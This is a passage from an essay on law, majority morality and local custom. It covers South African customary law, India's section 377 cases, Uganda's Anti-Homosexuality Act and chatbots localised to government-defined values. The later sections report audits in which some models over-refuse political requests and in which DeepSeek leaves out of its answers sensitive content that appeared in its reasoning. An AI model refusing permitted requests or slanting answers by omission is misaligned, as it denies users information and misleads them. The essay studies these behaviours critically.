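Supporters of living customary law think it gives women and other internal minorities a say that the official version denied them. Officials who collected rules from chiefs and senior men could easily miss what wives and daughters thought. A judge who asks about present practice can hear from these women. In *Mayelane*, the organisations that wanted more evidence included one for rural women.

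One criticism is that judges end up replacing custom with constitutional values. *Custom versus Customary Law* (Osman 2024) finds that South African courts emphasise certainty and protecting human rights when they decide which customs count as law. *Constitutionally Transforming South Africa by Amalgamating Customary and Common Law* (Mnisi Weeks) considers how far the country can establish living customary law on its own terms under the constitution. In *Bhe*, the court replaced the customary rule with a statute, and in *Mayelane* it added a requirement that six judges had not found in the existing custom.

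The criticism fairly describes what the judges did, but it does not show that they were wrong. The constitution protects equality as well as culture, and a court that applied whatever most people accepted would protect culture but not the equality of a woman who was outvoted. The *Mayelane* majority was also open about its reasoning, first describing the custom and then explaining why the constitution required more. Tsonga people can therefore say that the court changed their custom. They would find it harder to contradict a judge who claimed that the custom had always required consent.

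A different criticism is that proving a current practice in court freezes it. The Mail & Guardian described the *Mayelane* majority as turning a flexible principle into a firm rule. Families had been able to negotiate over a wife's refusal, but after the judgment her refusal was final. Once a judgment states what a custom is, lawyers will cite it for years, and it becomes a new official version of the custom. *Shilubana* offers some protection because evidence that practice has changed can outweigh an older finding, but somebody has to collect that evidence and pay for a new case.

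Fixed rules help people who would do badly in negotiations. A wife whose relatives and in-laws all press her to agree may be better off with a rule she can cite than with a flexible process. Fixed rules are more worrying when they give more power to people who already have it, as the official version of primogeniture did.

### What it costs to leave

If people who disliked a custom could easily leave, judges would have less reason to change it, and staying would be better evidence of the consent that Donaldson and Dunfee's theory requires. The South African cases suggest that leaving is seldom easy. In Umgungundlovu, people have a claim to land because they are members of the community, so anyone who gave up her membership would lose the basis of her claim to a home and fields. She would also lose neighbours who share food in hard times. Most families have graves there that are essential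 to their rituals.

Leaving would not have helped some of the people in these cases. The two children in *Bhe* were too young to go anywhere, and moving away would not have made them their father's heirs. Mayelane could have objected or sought a divorce if her husband had told her about the second marriage, but she found out only after his death. Her twenty-five years of marriage were evidence only that she had accepted being married to a man she believed had no other wife.

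Some people can avoid a custom without leaving the community. A woman who does not want to share her husband can insist on a civil marriage, which does not allow a second wife. But she has to think of this before the wedding and persuade him, and a woman who depends on her family's approval may not be able to insist.

Dissenters can also try to leave as a group while keeping their land and neighbours. The South African Government's *Pilane and Another v Pilane and Another* describes members of the Bakgatla-Ba-Kgafela community who led a movement to secede from it. Concourt Blog's *Pilane and Another v Pilane and Another* (2013) reports that their chief and his council obtained a court order barring two of them from holding certain meetings without permission and from presenting themselves as a traditional authority. The Constitutional Court set the order aside by eight votes to two. The decision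 protected their freedom to organise, which is different from a right to take the land with them. A successful secession could also leave some residents in the new community against their will.

Many people therefore stay and argue. *Traditional Leaders in a Democracy* (Buthelezi, Skosana and Vale 2019) collects case studies of people who live under chiefs and negotiate with their authority or resist it. Resistance can be dangerous. At Xolobeni, supporters of the mine assaulted a group of its opponents in December 2015. The following March, two unknown gunmen killed a leader of the mine's opponents on the same evening that rumours of a hit list spread. After that, a judge who asked residents about their custom could not assume that silence meant agreement.

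## India's law against homosexuality and the views of the majority

Section 377 of the Indian Penal Code, which the colonial government enacted in 1860, punished "carnal intercourse against the order of nature" with up to life imprisonment, and consent was no defence. In the litigation over the law, the government told the judges that most people disapproved of homosexuality. South African judges take evidence of a community's current custom, but the Indian judges had to decide whether disapproval could justify a criminal law at all.

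Indian courts reversed their position twice in nine years. In *Naz Foundation v. Government of NCT of Delhi* (2009), the Delhi High Court stopped the section from applying to consenting adults in private. The Supreme Court restored it in full in *Suresh Kumar Koushal v. NAZ Foundation* (2013), but five Supreme Court judges exempted consenting adults again in *Navtej Singh Johar v. Union of India* (2018). Much of what the two sides argued had already come up in Britain half a century earlier.

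### Devlin, Hart and Dworkin

In 1957 a British committee under John Wolfenden recommended that the law stop punishing private homosexual acts between consenting adults. People had told the committee that such conduct makes civilisations decay. The committee found no evidence of this and thought the argument often expressed only revulsion.

Patrick Devlin, an English judge, attacked the committee's reasoning in a 1959 lecture, "The Enforcement of Morals". He argued that shared moral ideas hold a society together, as its government does, so a state may punish immorality that threatens those ideas just as it may punish treason. He thought no area of private life was beyond the law in principle, but that the law should tolerate as much freedom as society could safely allow. In his view, legislators should ask what a reasonable person, such as a juror, would think of a practice, rather than count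 how many people opposed it. A ban could be justified only if that person strongly condemned the practice rather than merely disliked it.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963) that Devlin had no evidence that a society falls apart when people depart from its sexual morality. Devlin could avoid the need for evidence by defining a society as the moral views its members hold at a given time. But then every change in those views would destroy one society and create another, when most people would say that the same society's views had changed. Hart also distinguished the morality a group accepts from the principles by which anyone can criticise it. He thought that democracy gives the majority power to choose a government, but does not put the majority's moral views beyond criticism or make them fit to enforce.

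Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, made a different objection in 1966. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that a community's morality matters to its laws. Devlin's mistake, he wrote, was "his idea of what counts as the community's morality". Dworkin argued that a person must have reasons to hold a moral position, and he excluded prejudice against a group, a purely emotional reaction, a plainly false belief about the facts, and repeating what everybody else says. The person must also be ready to apply the same principle to other cases.

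Suppose 80 out of 100 people tell a pollster that homosexuality is immoral. When the pollster asks why, 30 say it makes them sick, 20 falsely say it causes a disease, 15 say everyone knows it is wrong, and 15 give a principle they also apply to other issues. The poll shows 80% disapproval, but by Dworkin's test only 15 people have taken a moral position. A count of opinions therefore can't by itself reveal a community's morality.

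The obvious worry about this test is that it favors educated people, who are better at producing reasons on demand. A devout farmer who has never had to defend his views might fail an interview that a lawyer with the same views would pass. Dworkin's point still holds against a legislator who has only the 80% figure. Devlin would also have wanted to know more than that, though he would have looked for the strength of people's feelings, while Dworkin would have looked for their reasons.

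### Naz Foundation: disapproval is not enough

The Naz Foundation, a charity working to prevent HIV, brought the Delhi case. Two government ministries took opposite positions in court. The Home Ministry defended section 377 on grounds close to Devlin's, saying that law cannot be separated from society and that Indians had not shown they were ready to tolerate homosexuality. It relied on the 42nd report of the Law Commission, which had concluded that most of Indian society disapproved of homosexuality strongly enough to justify punishing adults even for what they did in private.

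The Health Ministry's AIDS agency supported the charity. The agency estimated that India had 2.5 million men who had sex with men, and that over 8% of them had HIV, compared with under 1% of the general population. Fear of the law kept these men from seeking help.

The Delhi High Court held that the constitution's right to life and liberty protects private sexual relations between consenting adults, and that the state needs a compelling interest to interfere. Protecting children and people who have not consented would be such an interest, but public disapproval would not, because popular morality rests on shifting and subjective ideas of right and wrong. If any morality could justify interference, it would have to be constitutional morality, meaning the values of the constitution. The judges wrote that this must outweigh public morality, "even if it be the majoritarian view". They also held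 that disgust towards a vulnerable minority is not a valid reason for treating its members differently, which is close to Dworkin's point about prejudice.

The government's lawyer argued that Parliament expresses the will of the people and that judges should defer to it. The judges replied that they owe Parliament less deference when basic rights are at stake, and quoted an American decision under which such rights "may not be submitted to vote". Their reply is strong if private sex between adults is a basic right. The Indian constitution does not mention sex or privacy, so the judges first had to interpret "life" and "liberty" broadly, and a critic would start by challenging that interpretation.

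At the end of the judgment, the judges also claimed that the constitution's inclusiveness is a value "deeply ingrained in Indian society". On this view, the majority's disapproval was not even the authentic Indian attitude. The judges did not need this claim, because they had already held that popular morality could not decide the case. It is also hard to believe as history, since a society that long practised untouchability did not traditionally find a respected place for everyone.

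### Koushal: a "miniscule fraction"

In 2013, two judges of the Supreme Court of India mostly argued that the High Court had too little reason to interfere with section 377, and did not say that the majority may punish whatever it finds immoral. They noted that Parliament had kept the section through many amendments to the penal code, including one on sexual offences earlier that year, and they left Parliament free to repeal it.

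In its best-known argument, the Supreme Court said the High Court had overlooked that lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people were a "miniscule fraction" of the population, and that reported decisions showed fewer than 200 prosecutions in over 150 years. It is difficult to see why the size of the group should matter. A law that violates a right does so however many people it affects, and a very small group has the least chance of persuading Parliament to change it.

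The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the rarity of prosecutions. The Delhi High Court had reasoned that a law hardly ever used against consenting adults could not be necessary to protect morals. The Supreme Court thought that so few cases were not a sound basis for striking the law down. Neither court could learn from reported cases how many men had paid police to leave them alone. The charity alleged extortion, harassment and forced sex, and the Supreme Court answered that its petition lacked specific details and that misuse of a law does not make it invalid.

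The judges also held that section 377 punished acts, not a kind of person. They reasoned that people who have intercourse "in the ordinary course" and people who have it against the order of nature were different classes, so Parliament could treat them differently. This reasoning is nearly circular. A law against writing with the left hand would also divide people into two classes, but that would not show that punishing one of them was fair.

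The judges' argument was stronger when they warned against applying foreign decisions to India without asking whether Indian conditions were the same. The High Court had relied heavily on American, European and South African cases. But section 377 was also imported, and the judges did not examine the conditions of its arrival as skeptically.

### Navtej Singh Johar: the majority has no veto

In 2017, nine Supreme Court judges recognised a constitutional right to privacy in *Puttaswamy* and criticised the *Koushal* judges for writing of the "so-called rights" of LGBT people. The petitioners in *Navtej Singh Johar v. Union of India*, decided in 2018, included gay people suing on their own behalf, and the government left it to the court to decide whether the law could apply to sex between consenting adults.

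All five judges held that section 377 was unconstitutional where it punished consensual sex between adults, though it stayed in force for non-consensual sex and sex with minors or animals. Chief Justice Dipak Misra wrote that social morality may not be used "to violate fundamental rights of even a single individual". He rejected the argument from numbers for the same reason. In his view, constitutional morality includes building a plural and inclusive society, and courts must uphold it whether or not most people share it.

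Justice Rohinton Nariman rejected the deference that had decided *Koushal* in 2013. Courts presume that a law is valid partly because it was passed by an elected legislature, which understands its people's needs. Nariman held that this presumption does not cover a law made by a foreign legislature before India had a constitution. The *Koushal* judges could answer that Parliament adopted the code by keeping it, but inaction is weak evidence that the people's representatives support a law, because parliaments leave old laws alone for many reasons, including embarrassment and lack of time.

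### Which norm was the local one?

The drafting history gives little support to the government's claim about Indian values. A British statute of 1828 introduced the death penalty for sodomy in India. In 1837, Thomas Macaulay's commission prepared a new penal code with clauses on "unnatural lust". In a note that the Supreme Court of India later reprinted, the commissioners refused to explain these clauses because they believed public discussion of "this revolting subject" would do more harm to morals than the best law could do good. They therefore avoided a discussion that might have taught them what Indians thought.

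Officials who reviewed the draft disagreed about it. One called the practice a "horrid stain upon the land". Another, Colonel Sleeman, wanted to drop the clauses and leave such acts to "the odium of society". The reviewers noted that the existing law was almost never enforced, since only six cases had reached the chief criminal court at Calcutta in three years. Sleeman evidently believed that Indians condemned such acts and that their disapproval made a law unnecessary, but this was a British officer's account of Indian opinion.

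Older Indian texts differ in how they treat sex between men. The *Kama Sutra* describes it with little disapproval, while Kautilya's *Arthashastra* prescribes fines. One verse of the *Laws of Manu* requires a high-caste man who has had sex with another man to bathe with his clothes on, but another lists the act among offences for which a man loses his caste. Ruth Vanita and Saleem Kidwai collected many such sources in *Same-Sex Love in India* (2000), which the Supreme Court cited in 2018. These sources show that same-sex love was known in India before foreigners arrived. They also suggest that the British introduced life imprisonment as a punishment. But learned men wrote most of these sources, and they can't show what ordinary villagers thought.

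The Indian government gave conflicting accounts of section 377 within a few years. Its Home Ministry told judges in Delhi that the law had reflected the morals of Indian society when it was enacted. But in 2008, when a Swedish delegate at the United Nations asked about gay rights, India's Solicitor General answered that nineteenth-century Englishmen had come to India for its more liberal atmosphere, and that "against the order of nature" was essentially a Western concept. Each answer suited its audience, so neither is good evidence of whether the law reflected Indian morals.

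People often adopt foreign norms, so a norm's origin does not determine whether it is local now. By 1971, when the Law Commission wrote its 42nd report, Indians had lived under section 377 for over a century. Surveys are better evidence than the law's origin of what Indians think today. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked Indians about homosexuality several times. ILGA, an international federation of LGBT groups, also ran an online survey with the polling company RIWI.

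| Survey | What it asked Indians | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2014 | Whether society should accept homosexuality | 15% said it should |
| ILGA and RIWI, 2017 | Whether people in same-sex relationships should be charged as criminals | 39% agreed, 44% disagreed |
| Pew, 2019 | Whether society should accept homosexuality | 37% said it should |
| Pew, 2023 | Whether gay and lesbian people should be allowed to marry legally | 53% in favour, 43% against |

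The last two results are hard to reconcile because they appear to show more support for same-sex marriage than for the view that society should accept homosexuality. Opinion may have moved quickly in four years, or many people may have understood "accepted by society" as approval and a right to marry as being left alone. The 2017 survey reached only people online, who are likely to be younger and richer than most Indians.

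The difference between disapproving of homosexuality and wanting to punish it matters most here. In 2017 slightly more people opposed prosecution than supported it, although Pew found in the same period that well under half of Indians thought society should accept homosexuality. A government with only Pew's results could have claimed that the majority supported section 377, when the results showed only that the majority was uncomfortable with homosexuality. None of the four questions asked people for their reasons, so Dworkin would not have accepted any of the results as a measure of India's morality. Some of the reasons the government's lawyer gave in Delhi would have failed Dworkin's test. The lawyer argued that homosexuals needed medical treatment and that decriminalisation would spread AIDS, and the judges found both claims contrary to the scientific evidence.

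In 2014 most Indians probably disapproved of homosexual acts, but Donaldson and Dunfee's test also requires that enough of them comply with the rule against such acts. Whether they did depends on whom one counts. If only people who are tempted to break the rule count, that group includes the 2.5 million men in the Health Ministry's estimate, all of whom were breaking it. If everyone counts, compliance is nearly complete, though most people comply without being tempted to do otherwise.

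### The case against constitutional morality

One objection is that judges who appeal to constitutional morality impose the values of an educated elite. India's senior judges work in English, and voters can't remove them. The Supreme Court conceded part of this in 1952, in a passage that both the Delhi judges and the *Koushal* judges quoted. It said that judges' own "social philosophy" and scale of values inevitably affect what they think reasonable. It added that judges should remember the constitution is not only for people who think as they do.

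The objection is a serious one, but it also applies to section 377 itself. The men who wrote that law were a much smaller and more foreign elite than the Supreme Court, and no Indian had voted for them. If legislators are more conservative than voters, a judge who defers to the legislature may also be protecting a minority's morality. In October 2023 the Supreme Court declined to recognise same-sex marriage and left the matter to Parliament, though Pew found that year that 53% of Indians were in favour.

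A second objection is that the phrase "constitutional morality" has no fixed content. B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of the constitution, took it in 1948 from George Grote, a historian of Greece. Grote said that free government needs constitutional morality to spread through the whole community, not only the majority. Ambedkar added that Indians had yet to learn it. In the passage the Delhi High Court quoted, he worried that a government could pervert the constitution by how it ran the administration. He was not proposing a standard by which judges could strike down laws about sex.

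Judges have used the phrase "constitutional morality" to support opposite results within a month. This is a greater problem than the phrase's new use, since a phrase can acquire a new use without becoming meaningless. On 6 September 2018, Justice Indu Malhotra joined the other four judges in ruling that section 377 could not be applied to consenting adults. Three weeks later, the court ruled on the Sabarimala temple in Kerala, where custom kept out women and girls aged 10 to 50. The majority relied on constitutional morality in admitting them. Malhotra dissented, arguing that constitutional morality in a plural society lets believers follow the tenets of their own faith.

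The critics' case is weaker against the section 377 judgments than against the temple ruling. The judges in 2009 and 2018 could have reached the same result from the rights to equality, liberty and privacy without mentioning constitutional morality. The temple ruling depended more on that concept, because the constitution makes freedom of religion subject to "morality" without specifying whose morality applies.

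### The Sabarimala reference

The Quint's *As Sabarimala Plays Out in Supreme Court* reports that the Supreme Court decided the Sabarimala temple case by four votes to one. In November 2019, a bench considering petitions for review voted three to two to refer wider questions to a larger bench. These questions also affect women's entry to mosques and Parsi women who marry outside their community. One is whether "morality" in the articles on religious freedom includes constitutional morality.

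Nine judges began hearing the reference in April 2026. According to The News Minute's *Sabarimala hearing*, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta argued that the framers of the constitution meant societal morality, and that constitutional morality was a vague standard judges had invented. He said the 2018 judgment on homosexuality had wrongly relied on it. Chief Justice Surya Kant offered a different approach when he called the constitution's ban on untouchability "a principle of morality". If judges draw morality from particular articles like that one, they have less freedom than the broad phrase "constitutional morality" gives them, but the majority still can't overrule the text.

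The bench was uneasy about its role. Business Standard's *SC flags limits of judicial role in faith, cautions on core practices* reports a remark that declaring the beliefs of millions wrong is one of a court's hardest tasks. Justice Sundresh asked whether judges could decide such matters without hearing representatives of the faith, and Justice Nagarathna was wary of petitions from people not directly affected by a practice. The worry about outsiders is sensible, but a devout woman who wants to enter may be afraid to sue, and some of the people who represent a faith in court are the ones who exclude her.

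The judges also questioned the court's older test, which protects only practices that a religion's own doctrines make essential. Hindustan Times' *Nine-judge SC bench reserves verdict in Sabarimala reference* quotes Sundresh calling this test "elitist in a way". Critics of constitutional morality also call that standard elitist. If a court abandoned both standards, it would still need some way to decide which customs a believer may challenge.

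The nine judges finished hearing the case on 14 May 2026. On 25 November, Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case by December* reported that Nagarathna had hinted the judgment would come before the court's holiday began on 18 December. The judgment was still pending when Hindustan Times' *Kerala HC seeks chief priest, TDB’s response to transwoman’s Sabarimala visit plea* (2026) described a new dispute at the temple. A transgender woman said she had completed the pilgrimage twice that year before police stopped her in August. Officers told her that the temple's board had instructed them to turn transgender people away, and she asked to see a written order. The Kerala High Court has asked the chief priest and the board to respond, and it may have to determine whether the custom ever covered transgender women.

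Even a judgment that rejected constitutional morality would not restore section 377, because the penal code that replaced the old one in July 2024 has no equivalent. The government would have to persuade Parliament to create a new offence, and a court would then have to test it against the rights to privacy and equality.

### Uganda's Constitutional Court

Uganda also inherited a British law against "carnal knowledge against the order of nature". In 2023 its parliament passed a much harsher Anti-Homosexuality Act, with life imprisonment for homosexual acts and the death penalty for some aggravated cases. Only a handful of members opposed it. On 3 April 2024 the Constitutional Court upheld most of the Act but struck down a few provisions, including a duty to report suspected homosexual acts, because they violated rights to health, privacy and freedom of religion.

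The five judges gave weight to the majority's views, which the Indian judges had refused to do in 2018. They reasoned that Uganda's constitution requires courts to consider the country's norms and aspirations, that the Act reflected Ugandan society, and that elected representatives had passed it overwhelmingly. They also cited the 2022 American decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion, as an example of a court putting a nation's history and traditions above individual autonomy.

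The Ugandan judges had better evidence of a majority than any Indian government did. Pew found in 2013 that 96% of Ugandans thought society should not accept homosexuality. The question's wording alone is unlikely to explain a figure that high, but the figure does not show why people held this view or how many of them wanted life sentences.

The Act makes later surveys harder to trust because it punishes "promoting" homosexuality with up to 20 years in prison, and the court left that offence largely in place. A Ugandan who campaigns against the law may now be committing a crime, so Donaldson and Dunfee's condition of voice is not met on this subject.

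## A chatbot adapted to a government's account of local values

Uganda's judges had their own country's constitution to interpret, but a company that offers one chatbot in most of the world has no such text, and some governments want to tell it what their people value. In February, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was preparing a version for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi.

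### The version for the UAE

OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the country's government would use the new version. People he did not name said it would suit the local language, political outlook and restrictions on speech. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The companies were still working out the details, and content restrictions were only a possibility.

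The claim about the monarchy's line is one person's account of what one side wanted, so it does not show that OpenAI agreed. The claim is plausible, though, because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser. OpenAI also had a financial reason to please its partner. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, had bought OpenAI shares the previous October, and OpenAI was trying to raise another $50 billion.

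Retraining a leading model for one country would cost too much, so OpenAI planned to fine-tune an existing one, training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can change a model's politics as well as its dialect. For instance, trainers could reward answers in Emirati Arabic and answers that leave out criticism of the ruling family. Users would notice the dialect at once but might never notice that the criticism was missing.

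OpenAI's work in Abu Dhabi has since expanded. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) describes agreements signed in November, including a project to put government regulations into a form that AI systems can read. The systems will help officials check permit applications, starting with food imports. The National's *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (2026) adds that a G42 subsidiary signed a five-year deal to spread OpenAI's technology through government, business and education. Neither article mentions a version of ChatGPT with a political outlook, and OpenAI does not seem to have announced one by then. Nobody could check a chatbot's account of Emirati values the way an official can check a permit decision against the written regulation.

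### What OpenAI lets a country change

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) came out on the same day as Albergotti's report. It does not mention the UAE. Its example is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. OpenAI wrote that AI should speak local languages, respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". For ChatGPT and other products that it offers directly to consumers, it made four commitments:

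- Localization may affect language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented".
- People will have easy access to information that is critical to their safety.
- If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, each affected answer will tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it.
- ChatGPT will also identify any information that OpenAI has added.

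OpenAI also prohibits using any of its products, including those for governments, for purposes such as persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation and "eroding participation in civic processes".

OpenAI mentions law and culture together, but it lets law remove information from an answer and culture change only how the answer sounds. It has no separate category for government preferences, so a minister's wish should have no effect until it becomes law. But the UAE's rulers can turn a wish into law without answering to voters. OpenAI also does not specify whether "legal requirements" include an informal instruction from a ministry, which a court might never review.

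OpenAI sets no test for whether a value is widely held. It could ask people directly, through surveys or public votes, but the statement mainly describes what governments have told it they want. The lack of a test matters little if culture affects only tone, such as polite forms of address, but it matters more when users ask moral questions. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how its models should behave, the models are supposed to answer most such questions by presenting relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. A chatbot that tells a user what people in her country think about married women working is making a factual claim. The husbands in Riyadh misjudged one another's views on this, so even an honest official could supply the wrong figure.

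The consumer commitments might also not apply to the government version. In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI encouraged organisations that use its models to follow similar principles but did not require them to. If OpenAI supplies the UAE version as a product for an organisation, the chatbot could conform to the monarchy's views without breaking the promise about the balance of facts.

Such a chatbot may be acceptable if only officials use it. A ministry can reasonably want a drafting tool that states the ministry's own policy, just as it expects its press officer to. If the same chatbot answered citizens' questions on a government website, or taught children, many users would mistake the official line for a neutral answer.

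Avoiding a topic may be easier to justify under OpenAI's rules than slanting the facts. The 2025 *Model Spec* told models not to avoid a topic just because it is controversial, but OpenAI classed this as a "guideline", its lowest level of authority. OpenAI's limits on localization protected only rules above that level. A local version that refused to discuss the royal succession might therefore comply with those limits, though it could still break other rules if its silence misled people.

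A later promise has a similar gap. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeated that the company would never use system messages, the instructions it gives a model alongside the user's conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. As worded, this promise does not cover fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. The localization statement covers fine-tuning, but only for consumer products.

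OpenAI describes the *Model Spec* as a target that its models do not fully meet. In its own tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with it 87% of the time. That overall score does not measure how a version adapted to one country behaves. To check that, outsiders would have to ask the local and global versions the same political questions and compare the answers, which they could not easily do if only officials had access.

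### China's rule on core socialist values

China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. Providers do not have to show that most Chinese people hold these values or understand them as the government does. The list gives companies little guidance, because people with opposing views can all claim to support freedom. The rules' prohibitions are more useful to companies. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as requiring providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability.

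Outsiders have trouble observing how companies apply these rules because only the user sees a chatbot's refusal, whereas researchers can find and count deleted social media posts. Liu and colleagues therefore tested ten models, some of them Chinese, by changing one feature of a request at a time. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government.

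That last result fits poorly with the idea that the models reflect popular values. A chatbot that shared ordinary citizens' patriotism would presumably help one of them organise a rally in support of the government, whereas a government that fears any crowd it did not assemble would prefer the chatbot to refuse.

The experiments cannot show that the 2023 rules caused this behaviour, because Chinese models also differ from American ones in their training data and design. Companies may also go further than the government requires, because a provider that risks punishment for a forbidden answer but not for a refusal has a reason to refuse too much. The Chinese models did refuse some criticism of the government unrelated to organising people, although research on Chinese social media has found that censors often leave such criticism alone.

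*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with campaigns to influence public opinion, and it found large differences between them. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. Claude Opus 5, from the American company Anthropic, complied with 70% of harmless requests and 83% of China-critical ones. Moonshot, which provides Kimi K3, blocked 55 of 200 China-critical requests with a separate filter.

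A filter like Moonshot's applies only to the provider's own service, but a refusal that a model learned in training is copied along with the model. If a Brazilian firm builds a product with a downloaded Chinese model, Brazilians may run into refusals that no Brazilian law requires and nobody in Brazil chose.

### Should the company defer to the government?

A company that operates in a country normally has to obey its laws, and its local staff may suffer if it doesn't. Self-government is another argument for adapting the chatbot. OpenAI points out that only a few countries can build the most advanced models themselves. If everyone else has to accept an American company's preferred values, its employees will influence moral debates in countries where they do not live and nobody elected them. OpenAI shares some of this worry. It wrote that if its models decided which instructions to obey by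 its own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Refusing to adapt can also leave people worse off. A government might ban the foreign chatbot and offer its own, which would omit the same information without telling users. Someone who mainly wants help with homework or business letters would gain little if OpenAI left.

These arguments support deferring to a country's people much more than to its government. A government may be reporting its people's values, claiming authority to decide or protecting a way of life, and OpenAI's policy does not require it to say which. Emiratis cannot vote their rulers out, and most people who live in the UAE are foreigners, so "local values" there could mean those of the citizens, of all the residents or of the ruling family. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, which announced a data centre project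 with G42 and others, described the company's programme for governments as "rooted in democratic values". A chatbot that followed a monarchy's political line would fit poorly with that description.

Omissions can harm minorities the most, because they often need information that most of their neighbours do not. A migrant worker may want to know whether he can strike, and a woman may want to know how she can leave her husband. Albergotti reports that OpenAI would keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, adapted to local law. He thinks governments will find AI harder to control than social media because people can run open-source models on their phones. Such models give some protection to a dissident who knows how to install one, but less to the migrant worker, who may not suspect that the answer he received was incomplete.

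Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should not copy a population's values even when they know those values accurately. They want every model to meet a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above that minimum, a model may adapt to local conventions and reasonable disagreements, such as how much weight career advice should give to family. They note that roughly 30% of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. A chatbot that followed local majorities would have to recommend physical punishment in those countries.

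Some of their evidence is about conduct more than values. About nine in ten people surveyed in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through *wasta*, or personal connections, was common, but people can say that about a custom they detest. The figures on physical punishment, however, do measure approval, and a company that relied on majority acceptance would have to address them.

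The fixed minimum may not protect minorities as well as Kazeev and Phan think. They believe it would stop a model from endorsing domestic violence or caste segregation. But where the law lets a husband hit his wife, a chatbot could approve of it without stating a false fact or helping anyone break the law. They could answer that such advice is incompetent because it leads to bad outcomes. But they also write that the user's goal determines which outcomes count, and a husband who wants obedience may think the advice worked. To protect the wife, they seem to need a moral principle about how people may treat one another, which is what Donaldson and Dunfee wanted hypernorms to provide.

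### Leaving out the truth and stating a falsehood

Kazeev and Phan's requirements can also conflict, since a law may forbid a chatbot to be honest. Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that require leaving something out from laws that require saying something false, and think that companies can comply with the first kind in a reasonably honest way. Their example of the first kind is the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people have search engines remove certain links about them.

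Suppose a country bans "promoting" homosexuality, and a father who has just learned that his son is gay asks a chatbot whether homosexuality is an illness. The true answer is no. On Kazeev and Phan's approach, the company would proceed as follows:

1. It reads the law as narrowly as it legally can. A ban on promotion may not cover a medical question, in which case the chatbot simply answers.
2. If the ban does cover the question, the chatbot leaves out the answer and tells the father that the law required this.
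3. If the law forbids even that notice, the company publishes a general description of the kinds of content that the country's laws affect.
4. If the law requires the chatbot to call homosexuality an illness, the chatbot declines to discuss the subject, provided that silence is legal.
5. If silence is illegal too, the company must either obey or leave the market.

The distinction is clear for some of the possible answers and less clear for others.

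| What the chatbot tells the father | What kind of answer it is | What he is likely to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "No, it is not an illness." | Full and true | His son does not need treatment |
| "The law here prevents me from answering." | Omission with a notice | He should ask somewhere else |
| "Let's talk about something else." | Omission without a notice | The chatbot can't help |
| "Most people here consider it an illness." | Possibly true, but evasive | His son is probably ill |
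| "Yes, it is an illness." | False | His son is ill |

The fourth answer could do as much harm as the fifth, even if a survey supports every word of it. Kazeev and Phan would reject it, because their definition of honesty excludes false, misleading and strategically incomplete answers. But by that definition, a legally required omission is also somewhat dishonest, as they accept in the European case. The notice makes the second answer tolerable, because the father learns from it that an answer exists and that the chatbot has not given it.

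OpenAI makes similar distinctions in the *Model Spec*. It treats misleading someone by omission as worse than refusing to answer, and an outright lie as worse than either. In one example, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. OpenAI rejects a reply that changes the subject and one that describes the square's monuments and celebrations without mentioning the killings of 1989.

Real systems sometimes combine omission with assertion. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found few outright refusals. More often, the model's final answer left out sensitive material that had appeared in its reasoning and used language that matched the official ideology. A regulator could describe such an answer as a mere omission, even though it gives the reader the government's view.

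OpenAI's promise to identify added information creates another borderline case. The chatbot might show the father a notice, marked as a government requirement, that calls homosexuality an illness. The chatbot would technically be reporting the government's claim without endorsing it, but a worried father might not appreciate the difference unless the chatbot could add that doctors disagree.

The notices may not last, because a government that wants people to forget a subject has little reason to allow a message that reminds them of it each time they ask. Without them, the company would have to rely on a published description of the law's effects, which the father would probably never read. The company could also lose its licence if it reads the law narrowly and a court reads it more broadly, so its lawyers may prefer to block the whole subject.

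A law could also require the chatbot to say that the nation rejects homosexuality. This is a claim about public opinion, and Kazeev and Phan's distinction applies to it only if someone knows whether it is false. In Uganda at the time of Pew's survey, it would have been close to the truth. In a country where researchers are not allowed to ask about homosexuality, or where people are afraid to answer, the company could not tell whether the government was asking it to lie.

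## Chatbot rules drawn from public votes and surveys

A company that does not want to take a government's word for local values can ask people directly or watch what they do. Engineers recommended this before ChatGPT existed. *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), written by volunteers working with IEEE, an international association of engineers, advised designers to start by identifying the norms of the community in which a machine would work.

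That community could be as small as a nursing home, and the norms had to suit the machine's task, since a care robot needs different ones from a self-driving car. Universal human rights would limit which norms a designer could build in, much as hypernorms limit local norms in Donaldson and Dunfee's theory. The volunteers expected any first list of norms to have gaps and to go out of date. They therefore wanted machines to ask people when unsure which norm applied and to respond to complaints, and designers to be open about any changes.

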